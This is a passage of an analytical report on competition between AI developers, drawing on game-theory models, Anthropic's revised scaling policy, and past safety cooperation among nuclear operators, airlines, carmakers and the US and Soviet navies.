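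Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers could benefit from revealing internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside each company. Armstrong and colleagues find that information is dangerous, but in their model teams choose only once, so a team can use information about a rival only to decide how much to gamble. When firms can react to each other, they can also use information to punish cheating. Knowing that a rival has kept to an agreement is therefore more useful for safety than knowing how close it is to winning.

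Information doesn't help much if rivals don't trust each other. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and models two firms that can each stop permanently but suspect the other might never stop. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it is moderate, they might stop at once or race to disaster. If it is high, two rational firms will rarely race forever.

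Faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate. Each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, and faster detection reduces the downside of waiting. Stopping at once becomes the better choice again only if detection is faster still.

### More rivals and unequal rivals

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total hazard for a lab to accept it. A rule that slowed every lab equally would be worthwhile for the labs as a group if each month of delay reduced the hazard by 0.25 percentage points, because the rule would only postpone their profits.

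A single lab in a group of three demands 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, which triples the 0.25 points to 0.75. The chance of losing the prize to a faster rival adds about 7.5 more. With more labs, each demands more and puts a larger share of its computing power into making its models more capable.

| Labs | Hazard reduction each lab demands for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
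|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 points | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 points | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 points | 95% | 81% |

The direction of Gan's result is more reliable than its size, because the figures depend on his assumptions and are not forecasts. He took the 75% starting value from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. When he starts from 25% instead, a racing lab demands only 1.7 points.

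Gan's model also suggests that safety work alone is a weak remedy. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs would offset some of the added safety by racing faster. A rule that slowed all three labs to the pace best for them as a group would reduce the chance to 6%.

The labs would also slow to that pace if each one published every discovery immediately, because no lab could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

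Rivals are seldom equal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a lagging one that each choose whether to race or pause. Under some conditions, the leader pauses because it can probably win safely, while the lagging state races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake. An agreement between unequal rivals may therefore need to offer the weaker one something besides safety.

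There is some experimental evidence that people behave this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more, but it increased the player's risk of a setback. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference.

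People chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so. They also tended to take fewer risks when they were ahead, but the evidence for this was weaker. The two fullest analyses gave p-values of 0.048 and 0.113, on either side of the usual cutoff of 0.05. The researchers ran these analyses after their original predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before we rely on the results. A setback also harmed only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how people treat the risk of a disaster that would hit everyone.

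### Uncertain danger and shared disaster

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know the hazard exactly. Suppose instead that one firm thinks it is 0.3 and the other 0.7. The firm with the lower estimate expects to do better by racing, whatever its rival does, so it will race, and its rival can't prevent the danger by holding back. When developers disagree about the risk, the least worried one may therefore determine how fast AI is developed.

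Experts can't yet settle when competition to build AI makes everyone less safe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds. The experts ranked competitive dynamics among the five most severe of 24 AI risks and, on average, gave them a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. That figure is an average of opinions, and the survey's definition of a catastrophe also includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion, far less than the permanent end of all profits.

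Fear of a shared catastrophe may not stop rivals from racing. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe drops out when each side compares moving first with moving second, because it is the same either way. For example, if a powerful AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone no matter who builds it, letting a rival build it first doesn't make anybody safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can restrain themselves because a leader that slows down reduces the danger, at least until its rival catches up. Whether rivals hold back therefore depends largely on whether one party's restraint lowers the total risk or only changes who causes it.

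### The case for racing

Some people accept that a race is dangerous but think that losing it would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct this argument before criticizing it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best humans at every kind of mental work. The argument is that AGI can be built soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that domination by an authoritarian rival would be disastrous, and that the rival is racing or soon will be. A government that believes all this might reasonably choose to race despite the danger.

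The disagreement is about whether one country's restraint would lower the chance of disaster enough to justify giving up its chance of winning. Suppose country A values winning at 10, losing to country B at 0 and a disaster at −*D*. If both race, there is a 30% chance of disaster, and otherwise each is equally likely to win, so racing is worth 0.35 × 10 − 0.3*D* to A. If A stops while B continues, B wins unless there is a disaster. If stopping lowers the chance of disaster to 20%, it is worth −0.2*D* to A, so A should stop only if *D* is above 35. If stopping lowers the chance only to 28%, *D* would have to be above 175.

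These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about racing if only one of them thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction. Roussel and colleagues find a similar threshold in their model, where each state has a selfish reason to pause once a loss of control seems bad enough compared with the benefits of winning.

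The calculation also assumes that B will race no matter what A does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they argue that such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence its opponent through deterrence and offers of cooperation. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that a country that starts a race might lose it, or provoke a war by making its rival fear a sudden shift in power.

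These replies are persuasive against starting a race but weaker against continuing one, since a government may have good evidence that its rival won't stop. That government would still have reason to seek an agreement, because losing control of AI would endanger the winner too.

Another argument for moving quickly is that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to help with their work. If so, the safety threshold would rise faster when capabilities rise faster, whereas Fudenberg and Koh treat its speed as fixed. This is a good reason to keep building better models, but not to build them faster than researchers can study them.

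### A race to the top

Competition could also improve safety directly if companies copy one another's precautions or customers prefer careful developers. Anthropic hoped for such a "race to the top" when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy described dangerous capabilities that a model might reach and the safeguards each would require.

The hope was partly justified. Anthropic (2026) writes in its announcement of the policy's third version that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have done so, and note that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on these policies. Anthropic also says the policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the stricter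 safeguards in May 2025, and some other companies have introduced similar filters.

But Anthropic could implement those safeguards on its own. It says that the protections it might need for more capable models could be impossible without collective action. For example, it cites a finding by the research organization RAND that security against the world's most capable hackers is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A race to the top works best when precautions are cheap and visible. It is much less likely to produce a long delay, because a company that delays could lose its place in the market.

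### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic had seemed to promise such a delay. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as requiring the company to pause training of more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a new version without that commitment.

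Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others didn't, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

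The company kept some of its commitments. It promised to keep its existing safeguards, publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces at a similar cost. It also said it would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures and it had not yet matched them.

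Under these conditions, Anthropic is like a hunter who will go after the stag if the others do. However, Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions apply, and it requires "strong evidence" about every competitor that has such a model or will soon have one. Companies that hide their internal work could easily fail to provide that evidence.

The decision is evidence of competitive pressure. A company that had made safety central to its reputation dropped a burdensome promise and publicly named its rivals' behavior as a reason. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The theory predicts this kind of difficulty for a developer that tries to hold back alone.

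This is weaker evidence that competition has already made Anthropic's models more dangerous. The company wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful developers moved ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it had not yet had to choose between a pause and its market position. A footnote in the old policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought the company was unlikely ever to have paused.

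Anthropic also gave reasons other than competition. It found that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had become dangerous, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and it blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. Because a company has an interest in blaming its competitors for a decision that benefits it, we can't tell from Anthropic's explanation how much each reason mattered.

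People disagree about whether the change was wise. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to it, but came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its word, and some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. That loss of trust could make the race more dangerous, because rivals that don't believe each other's promises have less reason to slow down.

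A pause by one company might still help. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows to the pace that is best for the group, the other two reduce their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as a rule for all three would achieve. Anthropic could fairly object that Gan's labs are equally careful, while its own worry is that the most reckless developers would take the lead. But this objection depends on Anthropic being safer than the companies that would overtake it, which outsiders can't easily check.

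## How have competing companies cooperated on safety?

Competitors in other industries have needed one another's help with a shared danger. After serious accidents, American nuclear operators and airlines set up systems for sharing safety information that have lasted for decades. American carmakers also worked together on smog from car exhaust, but in 1969 the government accused them of using their joint program to delay pollution controls.

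### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and the operators there had made the same mistake, but nobody had warned the staff at Three Mile Island.

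Later that year, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects their plants. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), they did so because they recognized that one company's actions affect all the others. Every company operating a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged from the start, and INPO had 27 members in 2007.

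An invented example shows why the members would want to police one another. Suppose an accident would cost a plant's owner 10 units and each of the 26 other operators 2, because the public would turn against nuclear power. A repair that costs 3 would lower the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points. It would save the owner only 1 on average, so the owner would rather skip it. But it would save the whole industry 0.1 × (10 + 26 × 2) = 6.2, so the other operators have reason to make the owner do it.

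INPO inspects each plant about every two years. A team of 15 to 20 people, some of them from other operators, watches the staff at work and in simulated emergencies. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for inspections and other short assignments, and they could take good ideas back to their own plants. After each inspection, INPO gives the company's chief executive a private rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced).

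Members also tell one another about equipment failures and mistakes. They keep cost and power-marketing data to themselves, and INPO expects them not to use what they learn for commercial advantage. This restraint was easy at first because most operators in 1979 were local monopolies with government-regulated prices, so they had few customers to win from one another.

Pooling this information can reveal problems too rare for one company to notice. For example, INPO found that generator faults were causing about five unplanned reactor shutdowns a year, up from an average of two. With roughly 100 reactors in the country, that is one shutdown per reactor every 20 years. INPO began inspecting generators in 2004. Three years later, it reported only that the trend had stabilized and might be starting to improve.

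INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant. If a member ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can take it up with the member's chief executive and then with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make insurance harder to get. It had never needed to do this by 2007. The operators' joint insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also reads the inspection reports. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success mainly to chief executives' involvement and to private but highly critical reviews.

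### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a hard test of this private pressure. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a January 1988 letter to a director of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant. Austin, one of the company's top executives, forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors (Austin, 1988).

INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the company's two top executives. A year later they gave the plant a 5, the worst rating, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". The NRC criticized the plant's management in June 1986. INPO raised the rating to 4 that autumn, after the plant had improved somewhat.

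On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on duty. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers had first complained to the utility's managers, without success. In the utility's interviews, at least one person described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others had seen operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights.

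INPO had found serious problems at the plant more than two years before the shutdown, but its warnings didn't get them fixed, and the plant closed only after the government ordered it to.

INPO's pressure was more useful during the recovery. In August 1987 Pate told a board committee that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but that the improvements probably wouldn't last, because the company hadn't changed how headquarters managed its plants. INPO gave Peach Bottom another 5 the next month. By then the company had a strong financial reason to act, since replacement electricity was costing it an extra $5 million a month, according to the watchdog group TMIA.

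In his 1988 letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and senior managers at the NRC. When Austin forwarded it later that month, he wrote that management accepted full responsibility. By then the company had hired 29 outsiders and was looking for another to lead its nuclear work. We can't separate INPO's influence from the NRC's, since the plant couldn't reopen without the NRC's approval. But INPO had told the board that the main problem was at headquarters, which the company's executives disputed.

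### Did nuclear plants become safer?

Nuclear plants improved after INPO's founding, by INPO's own figures. In the early 1980s, a typical plant generated 63% of the electricity it could have generated by running constantly at full power, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, the median was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' total radiation dose and their rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

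We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every operator belonged to it and the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO also didn't prevent a dangerous lapse at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO blamed the incident partly on the plant's weak safety culture, which its inspections were meant to catch.

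Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities sold about half of US nuclear reactors to companies that competed on price. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would ignore safety.

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at the others, a method called difference-in-differences that cancels out improvements all the reactors shared. She found that safety improved after the sales and the end of price regulation. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, Hausman (2014) concluded more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

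She attributes this to competition, which gave managers a reason to avoid safety incidents. A company that sells electricity at market prices loses income whenever its reactor stops, and many safety problems stop reactors. A regulated utility's profits depended much less on how well its plant ran.

This argument is much weaker for a meltdown. Meltdowns are too rare for a study like Hausman's to measure, and the damage could be far more than the company could pay. A company might therefore be careful about everyday faults and still spend too little on preventing a catastrophe. Both groups of reactors Hausman compared also remained under the NRC and INPO. Her study is good evidence that competition needn't ruin an established safety system, but it doesn't show what would happen without one.

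edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* describes a study of American airlines, American railroads and British nuclear power after deregulation. The researchers found no evidence of widespread safety lapses, but warned that rapid change can cause problems during the transition.

### Confidential reporting by airline crews

Airlines are a harder case for cooperation than local monopolies because they compete for passengers on the same routes. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

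The Federal Aviation Administration began collecting reports of safety incidents in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and hazards to NASA. NASA's analysts remove the names, alert the FAA and the industry to urgent dangers, and put reports into a public database. In return, the FAA generally won't fine pilots or suspend their licenses for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

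This gives people a selfish reason to reveal their mistakes. But the number of reports can't show how common a problem is, because a rise might just mean that more people are reporting it.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

The airlines' other main safety program began after two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people. According to *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007), a White House commission set a goal in February 1997 of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. In April 1998 the FAA announced a joint initiative with the industry. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) took charge of the airline part, with members from government, airlines, manufacturers and unions.

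CAST's analysts studied past accidents to find their causes, and other teams planned how to carry out the remedies. ALPA's *Safer Skies*, an article in the pilots' union magazine, says the dangers they studied included midair collisions and crashes in which a crew flies a working airplane into the ground. According to GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a report by Congress's auditors, the airline safety problems the initiative chose had contributed to over three-quarters of fatal airline accidents between 1988 and 1997. To reach the 80% goal, CAST would have to eliminate nearly all of those accidents or benefit from progress elsewhere.

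Airlines adopt CAST's recommendations voluntarily, but the FAA can also make good safety measures mandatory. For example, it required airliners to carry a system that warns the crew when they are flying towards high ground. The airlines still compete on fares, routes and service, but they have little to gain from keeping a safety lesson secret, since a rival's crash can frighten their own customers.

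The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits the work of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, so we can't attribute the whole decline to cooperation.

The result also doesn't quite match the goal, which was about fatal accidents per million flight hours, whereas the 83% is a reduction in the risk of death. Suppose ten crashes in one decade kill everyone on board, and five crashes in the next decade each kill a third of the people on board. If the number of flights and the size of the airplanes stay the same, fatal accidents fall by 50%, but the risk of death falls by 83%.

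Later death rates are low but easy to misread, because a single crash can change them a lot. For 2018, the government aimed for no more than 6.2 deaths per 100 million people on board, and DOT's *Reduce Aviation Fatalities* (2018) gives the actual rate as 0.1. American airlines carry roughly a billion people a year, so a rate of 0.1 represents about one death. One crash that killed about 60 people would have brought the rate up to the limit.

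Collecting safety warnings helps only if someone with the power to act uses them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators found records of 85 earlier occasions, over about three years, when helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close near the same airport. The FAA had the data but had left the helicopter route open.

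### The carmakers' smog agreement

By the early 1950s, scientists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. In July 1955 the major American carmakers signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the others' patents on pollution controls. They also agreed to exchange technical data through the Automobile Manufacturers Association.

Agreements to share patents can be useful. Klein (1997), in *Cross-Licensing And Antitrust Law*, describes how the Wright and Curtiss companies each held patents that other airplane makers needed. Their demands for royalties made it hard for the government to buy enough airplanes for the First World War. In 1917 the manufacturers agreed to pool their patents, and each paid a flat fee of $200 per airplane for the basic patents. Klein, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division in 1997, thought that most cross-licenses were good for competition.

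But Klein also warned that a duty to share future inventions can weaken a company's reason to invent. Suppose a carmaker could develop a cleaner engine for $6 million. It would invest if it expected to earn $10 million from a few years as the engine's only seller, but not if rivals could copy the engine immediately and leave it with earnings of only $2 million.

Besides providing for sharing, the carmakers' agreement barred each company from releasing information about a pollution-control device, or announcing that it would use one, without the others' consent, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's decision in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973).

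This veto could help all the companies avoid the cost of installing smog-control devices. Few customers would pay extra for a cleaner car, because drivers breathe smog from everybody's cars. But if one company installed a device early, it would prove that the device worked, and the government might then require every company to install it.

### What the government alleged

On 10 January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying the patents of outside inventors.

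The best-known allegation concerned a simple device that returned unburned gases from the crankcase to the engine. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* puts its cost to the customer at $5 to $10. The companies had already fitted it to new cars for California. Fifteen states alleged in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) that the carmakers agreed in 1961 not to install it in the rest of the country until the 1963 models. The states said that the companies could have installed it nationwide a year earlier and that some had been willing to.

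In public, though, the carmakers appeared to beat a deadline by a year. According to Time's *Autos Blow by Blow*, a member of President Kennedy's cabinet threatened to ask Congress for a law unless the carmakers put the device on all their 1964 models, and they promised to install it on the 1963 models instead. If the states were right, the companies got credit for generosity while selling millions of cars without a device they could have fitted.

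The Justice Department also accused executives of lying when they said that new exhaust controls were technologically impossible for the 1966 models. A California law made exhaust controls compulsory once the state had approved at least two workable devices. Companies outside the car industry developed some, and the carmakers then equipped their 1966 models with their own systems. The outside companies could undermine the alleged agreement because they hadn't joined it and wanted to sell their devices.

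The carmakers denied doing anything wrong. The government had itself encouraged them to work together on pollution, and Chrysler warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" such work.

### The consent decree

No court decided whether the carmakers had conspired. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months without charging anyone. After eight months of negotiation, the government and the carmakers settled through a consent decree, a court order that the parties accept without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California noted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) that the companies would not settle if they had to admit liability, since an admission would have helped others sue them for damages.

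The October 1969 decree prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to let some of the restrictions lapse, but the court reversed this because the department hadn't followed the required public procedures.

The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California defined the harmful conduct more precisely. It still prohibited agreements to delay installing pollution controls, but it allowed joint research and joint statements to regulators. Anyone could use the patents the companies had pooled before the 1969 decree royalty-free. The order expired after five years.

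States and cities also wanted the carmakers to install pollution controls on cars they had already sold. In 1973 a judge dismissed their antitrust claims. He assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had made some agreement to delay, though the plaintiffs had conceded that proof of a specific delay was not at issue. He reasoned that antitrust law protects competition, and that the smog came from companies competing to sell polluting cars. The cross-license was not illegal in itself. The settlement left open whether an agreement to delay safety equipment is per se illegal, as price-fixing is.

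### Why sharing helped in some industries and not in another

The alleged delay remains unproven, and nobody can say exactly how many accidents INPO or CAST prevented. But the three programs' known rules differed in ways that would affect safety whether or not the disputed claims are true.

| | Nuclear operators | Airlines | Carmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What they shared** | Failures, operating data and inspectors | Incident reports, accident studies and remedies | Patents and technical data |
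| **What they kept competing over** | Little at first; later, electricity sales | Fares, routes and service | Car sales, but allegedly not pollution controls |
| **Who could enforce safety** | INPO through its members and insurance; the NRC by law | The FAA by law; CAST's remedies were voluntary | State and federal governments; the companies had a veto over one another |
| **What people measured** | Shutdowns, radiation dose and worker accidents | Fatal accidents and risk of death | No agreed measure of progress or delay |

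A nuclear operator or an airline could always do more for safety than its competitors, while a carmaker needed its competitors' consent even to announce a new device. Either kind of agreement could use the same committee of engineers, so we need to ask whether a member that finds a better precaution can adopt it without its rivals' permission.

An agreement on a minimum standard passes this test. In 2019, several carmakers agreed with California to meet stricter emission standards than the federal government planned to require, and they remained free to make even cleaner cars. Koga (2020) recounts that the Justice Department investigated them for possible antitrust violations and later closed the case. Such an investigation could easily discourage the kind of cooperation that the 1982 decree allowed.

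All three industries also needed an outside regulator. The NRC closed a plant that INPO had failed to fix. The FAA's promise not to punish honest mistakes persuades people to report them. The carmakers moved faster when governments threatened them with laws and when California tied its requirements to what outside inventors had achieved.

Secrecy had opposite effects in these cases. Pilots and plant managers are more honest when their mistakes stay out of the newspapers. Despite its privacy rules, INPO must still make sure the NRC learns of defects that the law requires companies to report. The carmakers' secrecy, however, could keep regulators from learning what was already possible. Confidential sharing is therefore much safer if a regulator can find out what the companies know and act on it.

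The industries also differed in how much one company's failures hurt the others. In the example with 27 nuclear operators, the others pressed for a repair because each would lose 2 units in an accident. If they would lose nothing, they would have no selfish reason to press for it. Carmakers were close to this situation with smog, since customers were unlikely to stop buying Fords because Chryslers polluted the air.

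AI developers could face both situations. If someone used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, the public would probably lose trust in every developer, so each has a reason to want its rivals to be careful. But a gradual increase in fraud that nobody could trace to a particular model would be more like smog. Developers would have much less reason to press one another to prevent it, so prevention would depend more on a regulator.

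## How have rival states kept agreements while competing?

American nuclear operators, airlines and carmakers all answered to a government that could punish them. Rival states have no such authority, but they have kept some agreements for decades, through wars and crises. In their 1985 article *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane describe three conditions that make it easier for states to cooperate under anarchy, meaning without a world government.

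Rival states must share some interests to reach a deal, though they can disagree about most things. Even then, they can miss one that would help them both if each misreads what the other wants.

They must also expect to keep dealing with each other, so that cheating today would lead to retaliation later. In the example of two developers that can test their models or skip the tests, the threat of retaliation deters cheating if the probability of another round, *w*, is at least one third. This assumes that the other developer discovers cheating after one round. If discovery takes *k* rounds, *w*ᵏ must be at least one third. With a 90% chance of another round, an agreement can hold if discovery takes ten rounds, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35, but not if it takes eleven.

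Finally, the parties must be few enough that they can detect cheating and respond to it. If there are only two, each knows whom to blame, but among a hundred it may be hard to tell who cheated, and each victim would rather let someone else punish the cheater. Axelrod and Keohane also warn that retaliation can turn into a feud in which each side thinks it is only responding to the other.

### Collisions at sea

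In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and often tried to disrupt each other's exercises. On 10 May 1967, the destroyer USS *Walker* was keeping a Soviet destroyer away from an aircraft carrier in the Sea of Japan. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016), the Soviet ship came within 100 yards 14 times in about two hours, and then the two hulls scraped together for about a minute. The next day the *Walker* collided with another Soviet destroyer, leaving both ships with small holes above the waterline.

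Each government blamed the other. The *Walker*'s captain thought the second Soviet ship had rammed his ship deliberately, because it signaled an accusation within two minutes, too soon for anyone to have composed it after the collision. *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* (Streifer and Sabitov, 2020) recounts the memoir of the first Soviet ship's captain, who wrote that the *Walker* had hit his ship. In Washington, the Republican leader in the House, Gerald Ford, suggested that American captains might need to use their weapons.

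The United States proposed talks in 1968, but the Soviet Union didn't respond until November 1970. The day before it responded, the British carrier *Ark Royal* hit a Soviet destroyer that had cut in front of it, and two Soviet sailors died. McKinney (2019), in a review of the historian David Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, suggests that Soviet leaders feared their own inexperienced officers might start a confrontation between the superpowers. If so, both governments shared the limited aim of preventing a young officer at sea from making a decision about war.

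Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention, according to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The two countries signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Its main rules were practical:

- Ships had to stay far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision, even when one was spying on the other.
- Crews could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or shine lights on its bridge.
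- Ships had to keep out of the way of a carrier that was launching or recovering aircraft.
- Pilots could not perform aerobatics over the other side's ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
- Each side normally had to give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft.

Captains could also explain themselves with an agreed code. A ship that signaled "IR 1", for example, was doing oceanographic work.

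The agreement left out whatever the two sides couldn't settle. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused. Moss, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, found the dispute still unresolved 45 years later. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the agreement also didn't limit the size or weapons of either navy. Both could still spy on each other and prepare to fight.

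### The yearly reviews

The two navies had to meet every year to review what had happened at sea, and between meetings they sent complaints through naval attachés. The American admiral who led the first review, in 1973, told his staff not to look for secrets and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that when an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, the American falsely told his furious counterpart that his side was still searching it. The Soviet admiral praised the American's honesty from then on.

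The reviews continued even when relations became much worse. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the following April the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon lawyer objected that a postponement would let the Soviet Union claim that the Americans had breached the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The American delegation went to Moscow on schedule but declined the lavish outings.

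In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese recovery work. The United States protested under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and the interference stopped. Earlier that year the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, had said that patterns of Soviet harassment ended after the Americans raised them at reviews. The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Each navy had a reason to keep the reviews going because it could use them to ask the other for changes.

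Winkler quotes an American delegate who said the Soviet navy was so keen to preserve the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the rest of the Soviet armed forces. Such a private benefit can help an agreement last, since it gives one part of a government a reason to defend it.

### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, cites a retired American admiral's figures that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. He also notes that no serious incident occurred in 1973 when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, while the two countries supported opposite sides in the Yom Kippur War.

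These figures can't show how much of the fall the agreement caused, because relations between the two governments were also improving in 1972. McKinney accepts that incidents became rarer and milder but complains that Winkler's history relies almost entirely on American sources. The events of 1983 are better evidence, because a specific kind of harassment stopped soon after a specific complaint even though relations were terrible that year.

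The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang is more skeptical. He argues that both governments cared most about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other military aims, and that the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing the tension. He may be right about the tension, but an agreement can be worth having even if the rivals remain just as hostile, because avoiding collisions makes an accidental war less likely.

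### The Black Sea in 1988

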